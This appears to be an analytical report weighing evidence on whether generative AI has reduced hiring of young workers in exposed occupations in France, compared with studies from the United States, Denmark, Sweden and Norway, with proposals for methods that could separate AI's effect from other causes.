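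INSEE says the fall in young people's employment can't be attributed directly to generative AI alone, because French employment is slowing overall and the sectors concerned may be in a temporary downturn. But activity in these sectors is still growing, and the fall in employment was sudden and seems to coincide with AI's arrival. INSEE therefore goes slightly further than the summary and thinks the figures "appear to suggest" that firms are adjusting to AI first by recruiting fewer beginners.

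In June 2026, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI and employment for the French Treasury (DG Trésor) in *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (English version: *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*). They write that AI replaces some workers but also raises productivity, which can increase demand for labour. They say existing studies are not enough to determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest. They do see an apparent slowdown in young people's employment.

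They also warn that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. An employer may prefer to tell investors that it is automating work rather than losing customers. The same may well apply to hiring freezes, so employers' announcements are weak evidence for AI's role. The redundancies that firms attribute to AI are mainly in finance and IT, two of the industries most exposed to AI, but IT firms were already cutting back after earlier over-hiring.

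The economists Simon Bunel, Axelle Arquié and Laure Baquero took part in the National Assembly's discussions in April 2026, and each has published on the subject. Bunel co-wrote the October study. Baquero's 2025 review for Unédic treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can affect many occupations in every sector. Such technologies usually take years to change how firms work.

Arquié works at Cepii, a French research centre on the international economy, and co-founded an observatory of threatened and emerging jobs. In *La concentration du pouvoir est l'un des plus grands risques actuels* (Alternatives économiques, 2025), Arquié argued that AI's largest effects on the economy and employment were still to come. If so, the fall in hires among young people could be the start of those effects, or it could have other causes and AI's effects could follow later.

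### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run several tests with the existing hiring records. They could plot the exposure gap month by month from January 2019, use the 2019 average as the base, and repeat the calculation without IT occupations. They could also look at young people's hires in occupations with few apprentices. If a gap of similar size remained each time, the boom, the technology correction and the subsidies could explain little of it.

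To deal with interest rates and falling orders, researchers can compare occupations within the same firm. One way is to estimate a separate effect of exposure for each month:

log(expected hires in an occupation at a firm in a month) = firm-and-occupation effect + firm-and-month effect + β for that month × exposure

The firm-and-occupation effect again accounts for lasting differences, while the firm-and-month effect removes anything that changes hiring equally across a firm, such as expensive credit or a bad quarter. β then measures how hiring changed in the firm's exposed occupations relative to its other occupations. If AI is responsible, β should be roughly flat before November 2022 and become increasingly negative afterwards. Most firms hire nobody in a given occupation in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers would model the expected number of hires rather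 than the logarithm of hires.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly controlled for firm-level shocks and still found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Others dispute how general such effects are. *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés* reports a study in which most differences in trends between groups from 2022 to 2026 were not statistically significant.

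With this method, a firm's decision to cut head-office jobs before factory jobs could still be mistaken for an effect of AI. The method would also miss some of AI's effect. If a translation agency lost half its orders to ChatGPT and stopped hiring in every occupation, the firm-and-month effect would absorb the fall in hiring.

Researchers would learn more from firms that received AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring. For example, a supplier of accounting software might give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its customers in January and to the rest in September. If hires of junior accountants fell before September only at the firms that had the assistant, it would be the likely cause, because both groups would face the same interest rates, subsidies and number of graduates.

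Firms in both halves would know about AI, however, so this experiment could not detect employers who were waiting to see what it could do. To detect them, researchers could compare permanent contracts with fixed-term contracts of six months or more, since an employer who is unsure about next year can still hire an analyst for this one. If uncertainty is the main cause, these fixed-term hires should stay level or rise in exposed occupations while permanent hires fall. If AI is already doing the work, both should fall.

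## Checking the French result against studies in other countries

ChatGPT reached most countries within weeks, but apprenticeship subsidies, labour law and economic growth differ from one country to the next. If young people's job prospects have worsened in the same kinds of occupation in several countries, purely French causes become less likely and shared ones, such as AI, more likely. Comparing countries does less to rule out higher interest rates, because rates rose almost everywhere in 2022.

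### What has to match

In the August 2026 version of their American study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The French shortfall in hires, calculated in the same way, is 22.5%. The American figure measures the number of people in work, while the French one measures new contracts, so the two results are not equivalent.

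A fall in hires usually produces a much smaller fall in employment. In an invented example, the most and least exposed groups of occupations each have 3,000 young permanent employees, with 100 hires and 90 contract endings a month before ChatGPT. If hires and endings then fell as they did in France, the most exposed group would be adding 5.5 fewer employees a month than the least exposed by March 2026. If that difference had grown steadily from zero, it would add up to about 110 people over the 40 months, or just under 4% of the group. With 70 endings a month at the start, the gap would be about 6%. For it to reach 19%, French firms would have to replace their entire young staff more than once a year. Measured in the American way, the French gap is therefore probably much smaller than the American one.

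The age band matters almost as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 points at ages 22 to 25 but only 5 points at ages 26 to 30, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The French study covers people aged 21 to 29, so the fairer comparison is with the gap for everyone aged 22 to 30, which would be about 11 points if the two age groups were equally large.

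The choice of exposure score seems to matter less, at least in the United States. The 19% figure is based on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. With five other measures, young people's employment still fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, while it grew in the least exposed.

Nearly all these studies start from October or November 2022, so their end dates can matter more than their start dates. The American shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, so a study that stops in 2024 should find a smaller shortfall even if the same trend is under way in the country it covers.

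The same relative fall can result from very different absolute changes. Young Americans' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That is a gap of 21 percentage points, or a relative fall of 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). In France, hires fell in both groups, so a young person who gave up on office work had fewer openings elsewhere too.

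### What the American payroll records show

The American data come from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the firms that were ADP clients throughout January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. As in France, there is no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

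The American and French results are most alike in how the gap arose. Since 2022, American firms have been hiring less, and fewer workers have been leaving. Among young people, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, which is again evidence against mass layoffs.

The American researchers also separated two kinds of AI use that the French exposure score combines. They used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to estimate how often people in each occupation hand tasks over to AI and how often they work on tasks together with it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, but showed no clear relationship with working together. This pattern is harder to explain by interest rates or a general slump in office work, because both kinds of use are common in offices.

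Anthropic published a study of the American labour market in March 2026. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among people in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but some evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of younger workers in those occupations. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 14%, according to Hisokawa (2026), in *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet*. This measure is closer to the French outcome than the 19% is, because it concerns people starting jobs. The first version of the hiring chart swapped the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March, as TechInformed notes.

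In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They concluded that the effect on total unemployment had so far been small.

### Objections to the American result

Critics objected to the Stanford study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One objection, made by Morgan Frank and colleagues in a 2026 paper, is that exposed occupations were already declining before ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers accept that the trends differed. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. They reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed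 the boom, which was over by November 2022. They argue that a return to normal cannot explain the other 17 points, which took exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

This is a good answer to the claim that the whole fall is an after-effect of the pandemic, but a weaker one to the claim that something other than AI was already causing a fall. The 13-point fall took about 29 months and the 17-point fall about 43, so the average pace was around 0.4 points a month both before and after ChatGPT's release. A cause that began in 2020 or 2021 and continued would produce much the same pattern.

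A second dispute concerns interest rates. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet pointed out that American rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August version, they add a control for how strongly each occupation usually reacts to interest rates, and the 18-point gap hardly changes. Occupations that react strongly, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the control relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software companies and consultancies.

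Controlling for education weakens the result more. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%. Controlling for that share halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. With controls for interest rates and remote work as well, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. They treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. In occupations with few graduates, young people still did worse where exposure was high, so education can't be the whole explanation. The published French gap isn't adjusted for education, and it could shrink in the same way if it were.

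The American sample is also less representative than the French one. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and they employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, where the gap could be due to chance. The results from the two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people doing better in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain some of the difference.

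The French hiring records largely avoid the problem of an unusual sample, but they very probably leave out civil servants. A French study of the whole workforce might therefore find a smaller gap, as the American survey does.

The researchers' own estimates from comparing occupations within the same firm have become less certain. Earlier versions led with one of these estimates, a fall of 16%. After the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations, such estimates still pointed to a fall, but their precision varied with the choice of firms. The August version leads with the simpler estimate of a 19% fall, and the researchers say there that they do not estimate AI's causal effect.

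The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, found little disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Its work is often cited against the Stanford study, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite it to support their finding that there is no widespread job loss. The two studies can both be right, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall among those in exposed occupations lowers total employment by about 0.6% at most, which would be very hard to see in national figures.

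### Firms that adopted AI

The studies described so far compare occupations, so they don't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examined this directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the online résumés of about 65 million Americans at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

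In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopters follows the same path as at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then falls about 9% behind within six quarters. Senior employment keeps growing with no break. The data provider, Revelio Labs, classes posts as entry-level or junior based on the job, the person's work history and their age, so the juniors here are not a fixed age band like the French group.

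Most of the fall comes from hiring. Adopters made 4.0 fewer junior hires a quarter than they otherwise would have, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. The paper reports the drop in hires as an 80% reduction from the pre-2023 average of about 5 a quarter. But that average appears to cover all firms, and adopters are more than four times as large as the average firm. If they also hired four times as many juniors, the reduction would be about 20%, which is much more believable and not far from the French shortfall.

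The main weakness of Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is that junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when hardly any firm could have automated much. They suggest that managers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, but they can't test this. A correction after the technology boom could also explain the early fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger remove much of that problem by comparing juniors and seniors within the same firm and controlling for shocks to juniors in each industry. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to surprise changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021.

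Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found a different result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saw no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who did not, and the researchers ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Of the users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

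Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms' own adoption lowered young people's share of employment by at most 0.14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the total fall of about 0.6 points.

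This resembles the French finding that total employment does not clearly differ between intensive users and other firms, but the Danish study also looked at young people separately. Neither study can detect the effect of employers delaying hiring in anticipation of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes and the economy as possible causes.

The American and Danish results may differ because they define adoption differently. The Danish study counts workplaces that encouraged staff to use a chatbot, which takes little effort and which 43% had done, while the American study counts firms that advertised for a specialist, a serious commitment that under 4% had made. Another possible reason is that the Danish records stop in December 2024. Bonin and colleagues, whose Danish data run a year longer, found employment below trend at firms that had adopted AI in 2023.

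### Sweden and Norway

The gap is smaller in Sweden than in the United States. Researchers at Örebro University used records of Sweden's whole workforce from 2019 to June 2025. They found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer, while employment of people over 50 in exposed occupations rose by about 1%.

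The Swedish team also used timing to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. Sweden's central bank first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so a fall in job advertisements that began between those two events can't be due to ChatGPT. In a ProMarket article about 4.6 million advertisements, the researchers attribute the general decline in openings to monetary policy and argue that AI has changed who gets hired without reducing total employment.

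The Norwegian study *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) is the closest match to the French one in age band and outcomes. It followed everyone aged 21 to 30 in private-sector jobs until February 2026, and counted new hires as well as people in work. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment in the most exposed fifth was about 2% higher after October 2022 than before, and new hires were about 4% lower. Neither difference was significant.

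The Norwegian result on hires is much less precise than the one on employment, with a margin of error from a 19% fall to a 13% rise. It is also an average over the whole period since October 2022, whereas the French figure of 22.5% is the shortfall at the end of the period. If the French shortfall widened steadily, its average would be about 12%, which is well inside the Norwegian range, so Norway's hiring data do not contradict the French finding.

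The Norwegian employment result does contradict the American one, because its margin of error excludes an average fall of more than about 2%. Even the American gap for ages 22 to 30, which would average 5 or 6 points over the period, is too large to fit within that margin. The French equivalent, an employment gap that reached 4 to 6% only at the end, would average between 1 and 2% and could just fit. But exposed and unexposed occupations in Norway were already moving apart before ChatGPT, so the true uncertainty is larger than this margin of error.

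The Norwegian study also shows that the result depends on which occupations are examined. Employment of software developers in their twenties fell rapidly after 2022 while it kept rising for those in their thirties, as in the United States, but this pattern disappeared when Hernæs and Kostøl ranked all occupations. When they ranked occupations by how much people use AI to automate tasks, they found hints that young people in the top fifth began to fall behind more visibly in the second half of 2025, although the estimate is not statistically significant.

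Hernæs and Kostøl also cite a Finnish study that copied the Stanford design and found no effect, and a British one that found slightly lower employment at exposed firms, mainly in junior posts.

### Where the French study fits

| Country and study | Data | Ages | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, October 2026 | Records of hires and endings, to March 2026 | 21–29 | Permanent hires | 22.5% shortfall in the most exposed occupations |
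| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls, to June 2026 | 22–25 | Employment | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| United States, Anthropic | Study of March 2026 | 22–25 for hiring | Unemployment and hiring | No systematic rise in unemployment; hiring down roughly 14% |
| United States, Hosseini and Lichtinger | Online résumés, to early 2025 | Junior posts, no fixed age band | Employment at AI adopters | About 9% lower after six quarters |
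| Sweden, Örebro University | Whole workforce, to June 2025 | 22–25 | Employment within the same employer | 5.5% relative fall |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | All private-sector jobs, to February 2026 | 21–30 | Employment and new hires | No significant gap |
| Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey linked to official records, to December 2024 | All ages, with early-career workers separately | Earnings, hours and employment | Effects on earnings and hours above 2% ruled out; no effect of adoption on early-career jobs |

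The French study's findings on who is affected and how are closest to those of the American studies. In both countries, the gap is large for young people and small or absent for older ones, and it comes from a drop in hiring, while departures also fall. When hires are converted into employment, though, the French gap is probably closer in size to Sweden's than to that of the United States.

The differences between countries do not closely match how much AI their firms use. Norway is among the heaviest users of AI in the world and has no clear gap, while France has been slow to adopt it and has a large gap in hires. Employment law might explain some of this. A study of job advertisements in 39 countries, cited by Hernæs and Kostøl, found that exposure to AI reduced openings more where employees have stronger protection. But protection is strong in both Norway and France, so the contrast between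 them still counts against the view that AI explains most of the French gap.

The separate French counts of hires and endings help explain how studies can seem to disagree. At the American adopters, the fall in departures offset only about a quarter of the fall in junior hires, so junior employment dropped quickly. In France, the fall in endings would offset nearly three-quarters of the exposure gap in hires if there were initially 90 endings for every 100 hires, and more than half if there were 70. A French study that counted only people in work might therefore have found little change, even though a graduate looking for a first permanent job would have found far fewer openings. If the researchers published monthly numbers of young permanent employees in each exposure group, anyone could calculate the French counterpart of the American 19% without assuming a starting ratio.
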